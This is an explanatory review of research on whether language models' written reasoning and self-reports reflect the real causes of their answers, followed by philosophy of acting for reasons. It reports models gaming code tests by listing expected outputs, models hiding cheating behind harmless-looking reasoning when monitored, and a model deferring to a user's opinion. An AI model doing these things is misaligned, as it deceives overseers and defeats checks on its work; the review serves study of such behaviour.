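In another test, they had a second model put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the original model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, 24% of those owners had at least four, and the model had to work out what share of the population had at least four. It correctly took 24% of 30% and answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6% and, since that wasn't one of the options, chose 4.67%. So it was using the figure in its written reasoning, even though the correct one was still in the question.

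The results varied widely across the eight tests, four of which appear in the table below. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

| Test | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
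| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied on its written reasoning most in algebra, where it did badly without reasoning, and hardly at all on easy science questions. Accuracy can be a misleading measure of this reliance. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many of the model's answers but raised its score by only one point, so it must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

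Two further tests checked whether something other than the meaning of the text was helping. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone was not enough for this model, although filler text did help the much newer Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. Rewording the reasoning made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the wording carried hidden information.

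An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. If a model corrects the planted mistake, its answer will stay the same, and the test will wrongly count the model as ignoring the reasoning. A model may also have more than one route to an answer, each sufficient on its own, so disrupting one may not change the answer even if the model normally uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that an edited text may also be so unlike anything the model would write that the model's response reveals little about how it normally works.

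Lanham and colleagues also found that on seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, models relied less on their reasoning as they got larger and as the sums got easier. This makes sense if a model uses written steps mainly for problems it can't solve without them.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a similar comparison on more recent models, using 100 school arithmetic problems. Asking for the answer alone gave a different result from asking for reasoning in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. But Claude's figure rose to 89% with five samples per problem instead of one. Drawing more samples can't affect whether the reasoning in each sample changed that sample's answer, so the measurements are probably unreliable.

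*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) combines the two approaches. It takes responses that fail the hint test, replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. The paper is right that reasoning can matter to an answer without mentioning the hint, but it seems odd to call such reasoning faithful without qualification. If the model argued for C only because a professor had suggested C, its argument may have produced the answer, but it still leaves out an important reason for the answer.

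### Straight from the prompt, or through the text?

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate these questions more carefully. They call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. Information can reach the answer through the reasoning (P → C → A) or directly from the prompt (P → A). They set three conditions for faithful reasoning:

- *Sufficiency:* H(A | C) is low. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so this means that someone who read only the reasoning would have little doubt about the answer.
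- *Completeness:* I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once we know the reasoning, the prompt gives us almost no further information about the answer.
- *Necessity:* changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The trigonometry answer could meet the first condition easily, because the fabricated calculation ended in 4. It would fail the second condition if the hint also directly affected the answer.

Jia and colleagues estimate how much an answer depends on each part of the text by calculating how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in the model's representation of each token. The prompt's share is the total sensitivity for its tokens divided by the total for all tokens, and the reasoning's share is calculated the same way. They checked their measures on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1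 in 54.3%. The sensitivity measure correctly ranked Qwen higher. Another measure, which compared answers before and after blocking the model's access to its reasoning, wrongly ranked Qwen lower. A comparison of two models is weak evidence that any of these measures can be trusted, but it shows that plausible measures can disagree.

A simpler test is to change the hint in one place at a time. If the prompt and the reasoning both contain the number 12, researchers can change it in the prompt alone and then in the reasoning alone, and see which edit affects the answer more.

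Completeness matters more for supervising a model by reading its reasoning than for judging whether the model acts for a reason. If the database agent rechecked the log before acting, the log would influence it directly, so its written reasoning would be incomplete by this standard. But a careful agent should recheck the log, and the agent would still be acting because the backup failed.

### When the answer is already fixed

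A model may keep reasoning past the point where it could have answered. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to find that point in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. At each stage of the reasoning, they predicted the final answer in three ways: by using a probe on the model's internal activity, by interrupting the model and making it answer, and by asking another model to read the text so far and name the answer, if any, that the first model had settled on.

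On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were usually right from the start, long before a reader could tell the answer. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the mismatch by how much faster the reader's accuracy rose than the probe's. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the two figures were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

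On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. In 215 of 522 responses to the recall questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout.

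Another question was about the output of a line of code in Python 3. The probe's confidence in the answer for Python 2 rose to 90%, but then the model compared the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. So reasoning can overturn an answer that looks almost settled, and we should be careful about dismissing the reasoning in the "New World Order" case too. Someone who is sure of an exam answer may still check the other options in case one is better. If none is, the check doesn't change their choice, but it was still a real check. To show that the model's reasoning in that case could not have changed its answer, researchers would have to insert a good objection and find that the model ignored it.

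The paper's abstract states that sudden realisations and changes of direction occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 on the recall questions show a smaller difference than this suggests. Such turns made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% in the rest. The researchers also found that the turns did not consistently come before or after a shift in the probe's reading.

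There is better evidence that much of the text is unnecessary. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident cut its tokens by 68% on the recall questions and kept 97% of its accuracy. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence cut its tokens by half and kept the same share of its accuracy. So even on questions that require reasoning, the model seems to write much more than it needs.

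### Which steps matter?

It is hard to tell from reading a chain of thought which parts affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model working on a geometry problem wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. The second raised that chance from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to make a sign error.

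They calculated these effects by having the model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counting how often it reached the same final answer. If V(s) is the chance of this from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding step a, the importance of the step is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

They called a step consequential if they could be confident that it changed the chance by more than 0.1. In mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved with its longer thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps met this standard.

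Other models were poor at identifying these steps. Even the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum that random measurement error allowed. Training helped, but mostly for reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that trained models rated most important, 55–60% were consequential in wrong solutions, but only 8–16% were in correct ones. So someone who reads a correct solution and points to the step where the model "saw" the answer is quite likely to be wrong.

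But an answer can depend on a step that isn't consequential in this sense. The shopkeeper is good at adding, so her chance of reaching the right total is close to 100% at every stage of adding up her bill, and no single line raises it. Yet if someone changed one of her figures, the total would be wrong. Du and colleagues make the same point about a model that works out a logical expression. Their measure finds the steps where the outcome was in doubt, which are not always the steps the answer depends on.

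This affects how we should read two of the paper's results. With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were likely to be correct from the first step rose from 24% to 61%, and the paper concludes that the model has effectively solved more problems before it begins to respond. But the model may just be more reliable at solving them as it responds. In another test, the model judged who was in the wrong in everyday disputes. Adding a hint raised agreement with the hinted answer from 37% to 95% and lowered the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. The hint clearly made the outcome more predictable, but the model might have taken its answer directly from the hint, or the hint might have led it to write an argument that it then followed.

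### Training models to write down what moved them

Hase and Potts train models to write reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model would do in a different case. They give a model a question with a hint, then ask a second model to read the reasoning and predict what the first would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state that the hint influenced it, and the researchers train it on the new version. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model followed the hint.

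On a set of logic questions, this raised the share of influenced answers that a reader could detect from 12% to 87%, with false alarms in less than 3% of the other cases. The low rate of false alarms matters because a model could otherwise do well by attributing every answer to a hint. In one question, the user asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat the doughnut her husband had been saving, and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, GPT-OSS 120B argued that eating it was a minor matter and answered no. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate but still answered no, writing that it would adjust its answer to fit the user's opinion. This account was more honest, even though deferring to the user is a worse reason for the answer.

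The training worked much less well when the hint was evidence against an option. On a score that combines detection and false alarms, Qwen3 235B improved from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. For more general changes to the question, such as asking about the least likely option instead of the most likely, readers' predictions improved by about two percentage points. So the models seem to have learned to report a certain kind of influence rather than everything that influences their answers.

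Jia and colleagues keep the same reward but change how the model learns from it. In their most successful method, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changing the model's weights. They tested it on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught a small model to follow the hint even when it was wrong, often without mentioning it. With the new method, the model mentioned the hint much more often and made fewer mistakes when the hint was wrong. Changing the hint in the reasoning also affected the answer at least as much as changing it in the prompt, whereas ordinary training made the model depend more and more on the prompt. The effect of changing the reasoning is better evidence than the higher rate of mentions, because it shows that the reasoning helped produce the answer.

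In a second task, models had to repair faulty code. They learned to cheat by writing programs that simply listed the expected results of the visible tests. The new method did not reduce the cheating, and models passed only about a third of the hidden tests whichever method was used. But their reasoning usually included the trick after the new method, while it almost never did after ordinary training.

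Training that targets a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning misleading. Barez and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI, who rewarded models for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain what a model does unless someone has checked it. They set four requirements for a faithful explanation. The steps must be *causally relevant*, so that changing a step can change the answer. The answer must *causally depend* on the reasoning and not on some hidden factor. The explanation must be *complete* and include everything critical to the answer. The reasoning must also be *sound* by the standards of logic or other relevant standards.

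They think the problem is common. A language model classified 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought as relying on them as a true account of how a model works. Among papers on medicine, the figure was 40% (14 of 35).

Soundness doesn't seem to belong among the four requirements. The man who saw Terry's car in the driveway and fallaciously concluded that Terry had taken the bus would give a faithful account of his reasoning if he repeated the fallacy. Barez and colleagues admit that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but they still treat all four requirements as necessary. Completeness is more reasonable than it sounds, because they ask a model to report only the important causes, not every internal computation.

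The main reply is that written reasoning is informative when a model can't do the task without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues and the evaluation organisation METR both argued along these lines in 2025, and Du and colleagues summarise them as finding that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well. If a model can't multiply two large numbers without writing out the steps, its answer has to depend on those steps. The same would apply to a model that was planning something harmful and complicated. Part of the plan would have to appear in the text, so a supervisor wouldn't need a full account of the model's motives.

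The experiments mostly support this. The model Lanham tested relied on its reasoning for algebra but not for easy science questions, and DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard questions formed as it wrote. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning may play a larger part in difficult tasks, and conclude that researchers should test faithfulness task by task. The two sides are closer than the title of Barez's paper suggests, and differ mainly on how much to trust an untested chain of thought.

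But the reply has two limits. First, whether a task requires written reasoning depends on the model. Larger models can do more without it, so written reasoning that was informative about one model may be much less informative about its successor. Second, a model that needs to write out its working may not need to write anything to choose which answer to work towards. If a professor suggests an answer, the model may need a long written derivation to reach it, but the suggestion can influence the model without appearing in the text.

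Engineers could test what the database agent's reasoning shows about its reasons by changing "failed" to "completed" in what it wrote and leaving the log alone. If the agent then moves the database, the original sentence was helping to produce its decision, and in a way that fit what the sentence supported. The failed backup could then be one of the agent's reasons for waiting, even if something it never mentioned, such as an instruction to be cautious, also inclined it to wait. Similarly, the coach who cares about both the turn and the goal does act because it is his daughter's turn, although he tells the parent only one of his two reasons.

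If the agent still waits after the edit, its written sentence may have had no effect on the decision, but the failed backup may still have been its reason for waiting, since the agent could have learned of the failure directly from the log. The engineers would have to change the log as well before they could conclude that the agent was waiting for some other reason, or for none.

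## Can a model say correctly why it acted?

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working. One part of the network roughly estimates the total, while another works out the last digit from a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate is 95, so the model answers "95". But when the researchers asked how it had got this answer, the model described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

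This explanation is partly right, because the 6 and the 9 did determine the last digit. But the researchers found no sign that the model had carried a 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums "in its head". If so, its explanations will be right only when it happens to calculate the way people do. This explanation also came after the answer, so it can't have helped produce the answer, as a chain of thought can.

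Even a correct explanation may just repeat what most people would say, as when a model chooses the larger of two flats and explains that it wanted more space. To find out whether a model can report why it acted, researchers need choices that common sense can't explain.

### Macbeth buys a flat

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such choices by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to decide on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between flats that differed in five respects, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character preferred the option with the higher total

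w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + w₅o₅

where each w is a weight and each o is the option's score on that attribute. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data contained 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

The researchers then had the models make new choices and calculated from these how heavily each model weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to consider a choice and report only the weights they were using. The reported and calculated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 would be a perfect match. Versions of the models without this training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights from their earlier choices, because they couldn't see them.

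A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the real weights. But training the models on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. It also raised the correlation for preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

Reporting these weights is fairly close to reporting a motivating reason. If a model gives floor area a large positive weight, extra space counts in favour of a flat when the model chooses, and the model's report describes how much. However, Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. The training that gave a model its preferences may also have made it tend to describe them correctly, without the descriptions depending on the preferences.

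In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tried to settle this by looking inside open models trained in the same way. After 1,000 steps of training, Qwen3-32B's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to give reports. So the model learned to act on its preferences before it could describe them. Early in training, it had the opposite problem to Lois, who could report the salmonella but not act on it.

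The later version seems to have stored its preferences in earlier layers, where the parts of the network that produce descriptions could perhaps use them. To test this, the researchers took a smaller model that reported its preferences badly and repeated its training, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate.

Atkinson and colleagues also measured whether the same parts of a model contributed to its choices and its reports. They compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that made similar choices but reported badly. On a scale where 1 means the two tasks used the same parts in the same proportions, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. This is some evidence that accurate reports depend on the preferences they describe. But all the accurate models were built on the step-3,000 version and all the inaccurate ones on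 the step-1,000 version, so other changes between those versions may explain part of the difference. The two groups' scores also overlapped too much to classify a single model by its score. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model whose reports are true but don't come from the preferences they describe.

### Planting a thought

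Researchers can also test whether a report depends on an internal state by creating the state and checking whether the model reports it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activity in response to a word such as "dust", subtracted the model's average activity for other words, and added the difference to its activity in another conversation. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that researchers might plant a thought this way and asked whether it noticed one.

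With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the planted concept about 20% of the time. An answer counted only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the word, since otherwise it might have worked out the concept by reading its own output. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to notice anything. Planting concepts also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Lindsey adds that the model may have invented much of what it wrote about these thoughts, such as how they felt.

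Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass this test by detecting that something is unusual, without detecting that anyone has changed its internal activity. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic, but the researchers planted no thought. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had produced results like Claude's on the original test, often classified these new trials as planted thoughts too. The models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer.

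This is a good objection to the claim that these models can tell where an unusual state came from. It is weaker against Lindsey's result, partly because Singh and colleagues couldn't test the same Claude model, and partly because detecting that something is odd wouldn't be enough to identify the concept as dust. However, planting a concept also makes a model more likely to write the word for it, which could help it name the right one.

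The latest results suggest that some of these tests are easier than they look. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its internal activity during one of them, and asked it which one. Early in the model's training, a probe could identify the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of training, the model had reached 89.6%. But even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The alteration is easy to detect, so a model that learns to detect it may still be unable to report how it chose a flat or added two numbers.

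### Does a model know itself better than others do?

People usually know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to rely on outward signs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain *privileged access*, a way of knowing about one's own states that isn't available to others. A model with privileged access should be able to describe itself better than another model could describe it from the same evidence.

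Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for this advantage in 21 open models. They took pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, and measured which one each model was more likely to write. They also asked each model which was better English. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point.

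Models that correctly report their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, seem to judge it from the style of the text, which anyone could read. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a Gemini model that could correctly report its temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it.

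These results don't rule out all privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that models can have it for some tasks in favourable conditions, but not reliably. A model's report of why it acted can also be correct without privileged access, just as a man can be right about why he slammed the door even if his wife knows the reason as well as he does.

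*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' reported motivation with their behavior. The models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks, from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, they chose one of two tasks and carried it out. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average than the other. Higher ratings also went with better work, as judged by another model, although the correlation was only 0.33. Telling the models that their effort would make no difference lowered their ratings and made them avoid the task.

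So the ratings predict behaviour, but this doesn't require self-knowledge. The models gave low ratings to tasks like counting to a billion, and anyone could guess that a system trained on human writing would avoid those. A rating also doesn't identify a reason. A person may be keen to take a job because of the pay or because of the view from the office.

### People make up reasons too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. In their best-known example, shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position.

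In experiments on *choice blindness*, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues first reported in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch, and some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

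The stockings experiment shows that people can be unaware of an explanatory reason. Being on the right doesn't count in favour of a pair of stockings, so the shoppers weren't leaving out a consideration they had acted on. Choice blindness is better evidence about motivating reasons, because nobody can have chosen a face because of earrings it wasn't wearing. But both experiments used choices with little at stake, where people may have had no clear reason to remember, so they don't show that people are usually wrong about why they changed jobs or went to the doctor.

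Lindsey ran a test similar to the choice blindness experiments on Claude. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into one of its replies, where it made no sense, and then asked about it. Claude normally said the word was an accident. But if they also planted the concept of bread in its activity from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. So Claude seems to have checked the word against its earlier internal state, which many of Johansson's participants failed to do, although the researchers could fool it just as easily by changing that state.

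People and models may be similarly accurate at reporting how much weight they give each factor in a choice. Plunkett and colleagues report that the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 for their trained models. The comparison is rough because the models had been trained to give such reports and were describing the preferences of invented characters.

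### Answering "Why?" without looking

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), described intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If a man is asked why he is sawing Smith's plank, and he had no idea it was Smith's, the question doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply if he knows what he is doing only by observation, as when he notices that he is dripping paint on the floor. People don't normally have to watch themselves to find out what they are doing. Someone pumping water into a tank doesn't look at their arm and infer that they are filling the tank.

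An agent's knowledge of what it is doing differs from introspection. A model that detects a planted thought is still observing something, even if that is its own internal activity. Anscombe explained the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the record. An agent's knowledge of what it is doing is like the shopper's list, because it guides the action and doesn't merely record it.

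If acting for a reason requires being able to answer "Why?" in this way, we can explain why Davidson's climber doesn't let go of the rope for a reason when his nerves loosen his grip, which causal theories struggle to do. He discovers that his hand has opened much as a bystander would, whereas a climber who lets go in order to survive knows what he is doing and why without having to find out. More generally, a consideration that someone could discover only by studying their own behaviour seems to have influenced them without being their reason for acting, like the bad night that led to the early-morning vacuuming.

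An agent can apparently act for a reason that it would sincerely deny. Suppose a woman has stopped visiting her uncle and blames the long drive. She still drives to see a friend in the same town, delivers her uncle's birthday present when she knows he is out, and would start visiting again if he apologised for insulting her. The insults give her a reason to stay away, and her behaviour fits that reason in detail. They seem to be why she stays away, although she would give another reason. A follower of Anscombe could reply that she does know her reason and is hiding it from herself. That may be true of some people, but the only evidence for it here is her behaviour, which is equally good evidence that people can act for reasons without knowing what they are.

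Anscombe's requirement would also exclude a toddler who eats her cereal because it tastes good but can't answer "Why?" Explaining an action is a separate task that requires memory and language, and an agent can act for a reason and still fail to explain it. So the requirement seems too strong, although being able to answer may still be good evidence that someone acted for a reason. The same point counts against doxastic theories of basing if they let a mistaken belief about one's reasons determine what those reasons are.

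In the addition example, the researchers asked Claude *how* it got 95, not why it gave that answer. If they had asked why, it could have replied that the user wanted the total and the total is 95. On Anscombe's view, the rough estimate might be like the muscle movements in a writer's hand, which most writers can't describe even though they write for reasons. So Claude's wrong description of its method doesn't show that it had no reason to answer "95".

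Anscombe's view raises a different worry, which is that Claude's answer to "Why?" could be true and still not express the kind of knowledge that guides an action. People know when they are carrying a 1, but Claude said it had carried a 1 when it hadn't. If it described its method by imitating what people write, it may also be imitating them when it answers that the user wanted the total.

If an agent can misreport its reasons, the estimate and the last digit may themselves have been the model's reasons for answering 95. Each supports that answer, and together they produced it. The researchers also found the model using the same link between 6 and 9 in other tasks, such as predicting the year in a citation. When they replaced it with the link for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the last digits were now 9 and 9. So the link, like the Texas features in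 the Dallas experiment, affects the output in a way that fits what it supports. On Baum and colleagues' functional picture, though not on Graff's view, that could be enough to make the link one of the model's reasons, whatever the model writes afterwards.

### Changing the list or the shopping

If a model's description of itself doesn't match its behaviour, developers can change either one. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose training models to make the two agree. Ordinary training scores each output separately, so it can reward a good explanation and a good decision even if they contradict each other. Pres and colleagues add a score, φ, for how well several outputs fit together. For example, φ could be 0 if a model's description fits its behaviour and −1 if it doesn't. One version of the training then tries to maximise

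L(θ) + λE[φ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, L is the ordinary training objective, E[φ] is the average consistency score, and λ sets how much consistency matters.

In one direction, which Pres and colleagues call self-description, the behaviour stays the same and the model learns to describe it better. Claude, for example, would learn to answer that it had estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately. Some evidence suggests that models are well placed to learn this. Atkinson and colleagues cite *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) as finding that models need much less data to learn to explain themselves than to explain other models.

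Self-alignment goes in the other direction, keeping the description and changing the behaviour to fit it. Claude would learn to add by carrying the 1, as it says it does. That seems pointless for addition, but it makes more sense for an agent that promises never to move a database without a working backup. If the agent then moves one without a backup, the company will want it to change its behaviour, not its promise. This is closer to Anscombe's shopper, whose purchases are supposed to match his list, although a model trained in this way may just have habits that match its description. The description would guide the model only if it helped produce the action at the time of acting, as written reasoning sometimes does.

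Pres and colleagues accept that a model could become consistent in unhelpful ways, for instance by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They also cite an experiment in which training for consistency made models more inclined to flatter users. In addition, φ compares outputs, so a model could get a perfect score by learning a true description of its behaviour that doesn't depend on what causes the behaviour. Such a model would be a correct confabulator, and its description might stay the same when its reasons changed. To detect this, developers would need something like Atkinson and colleagues' internal comparison, or they would need to change the model's preferences and check whether its reports change too.

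This matters most to the people who have to answer for a system's recommendations. Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith argue that someone responsible for a decision made with AI needs an explanation that gives the system's reasons. For Herbert, the personnel manager whose system left April out of its top three, a detective's record would be enough if it was accurate and would have been different had the system's reasons been different. It doesn't matter to him whether the system also knows its reasons in Anscombe's way.

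Asking the system is the easiest way to get such a record, but even with a correlation of 0.75, the system could be wrong about the one attribute that matters. Plunkett's models also reported only on the five attributes the researchers listed. If Herbert asks a hiring system about grades, experience and languages, it might describe all three correctly and never mention race. He would have to ask about race as well, then check the answer by changing the details that indicate April's race and seeing whether her ranking changes.

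## Does any argument show that machines cannot act for reasons?

If April's ranking changes when Herbert changes the details that indicate her race, he has found a cause of the ranking. But some philosophers would deny that he has found the system's *reason* for it, because they think machines, or at least machines of this kind, can't have reasons.

The arguments that machines cannot act for reasons differ in scope. Some would apply to any possible machine, some to anything that can't feel, some to all language models, and some only to systems with faults that engineers might fix. Several are also about moral responsibility, which takes more than acting for a reason. A toddler can eat her cereal because it tastes good, but people don't hold her morally responsible for making a mess.

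### Machines made for a purpose

The broadest argument is about design. *Machine Intentions* describes sceptics who reason roughly as follows:

1. The design of an artifact completely determines its purpose and function.
2. Nothing with a purpose and function fixed in this way can act of its own accord.
3. So no artifact can act of its own accord.

On this view, whatever a Mars rover does is just an extension of what its makers do.

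The first premise doesn't fit neural networks well. *Against Coercion* points out that engineers write the procedure that trains a language model, but not the concepts and rules the model ends up with. A sceptic could reply that training is just a less direct way of designing. Even if that's right, something can act for a reason without acting of its own accord. A conscript ordered to dig a trench may dig it behind a hedge because the hedge will hide it. At most, the argument shows that a machine's ultimate goals belong to someone else.

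Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, defends the narrower claim that the way artificial systems are designed normally prevents them from being moral agents, which must both respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous. A machine could respond to moral reasons by deferring to people's moral judgements, but then it wouldn't be responsible for what it did. Gudmunsen thinks a system that evolved, instead of being designed in the usual way, might meet both conditions. On this argument, a machine without autonomy could still respond to reasons.

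### Weapons and the right reasons

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), they thought that existing objections tended to depend on flaws that could be fixed. If today's weapons can't follow the laws of war, for example, better ones might. They wanted an objection that would hold however much the weapons improved. According to Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), they argued that it would be wrong to use these weapons even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as people do, because they couldn't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death.

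Purves and colleagues support the idea that reasons matter in war with the case of a racist who joins the army to kill people of a race he hates. He fights in a just war and obeys all its rules, but there is still something wrong with sending him. An autonomous weapon wouldn't hate anyone, but they think it would also fail to act for the right reasons. In its first version, their argument uses Davidson's view that a reason is a belief paired with a desire:

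1. To act for a reason, an agent must have a belief and a desire that lead it to act.
2. Autonomous weapons have no beliefs or desires.
3. So autonomous weapons can't act for reasons, and therefore can't act for the right ones.

The second version replaces the first premise with the claim that an agent must *take* something to be a reason. For T. M. Scanlon, this means having an attitude like a belief that a consideration favours the action. For Mark Schroeder, the consideration must strike the agent as salient, so that the agent finds itself thinking about it when it thinks about the action. Purves and colleagues hold that a machine can't meet either condition.

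*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) answers the first version well. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and this belief leads her to take her passport to Zurich, although having the belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for one. If beliefs and desires are states that work together to produce actions, neither concept excludes machines. Whether a particular machine has such states is then an empirical question, and the case that language models have something like beliefs is stronger than the case that they have lasting desires of their own.

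The second premise may well be true of the weapons that Purves and colleagues had in mind, which were good at fighting but couldn't play chess or hold a conversation. But if it is true only of those weapons, their objection is as contingent as the ones they wanted to replace. To make it permanent, they would have to show that no machine could ever have beliefs or desires. Semler notes that they suggested conscious experience as a plausible requirement for moral judgement, and that two of them, together with Brian Talbot, later argued that robots can't act for reasons because they lack consciousness. Semler objects that they don't explain why consciousness is necessary.

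The second version is harder to answer, because a missile can steer towards heat without taking the heat to favour anything. Requiring a conscious thought about reasons would rule out the toddler too. But if taking a fact to favour an action requires a tendency to respond differently when the fact stops favouring it, a machine could have that tendency, and engineers could test for it. Lord also requires an agent to be disposed, when deliberating, to think that the fact favours the action. If what a language model writes helps to determine what it does, the model seems more likely than Lord's dog to meet this condition, because it can write out the considerations for and against an action.

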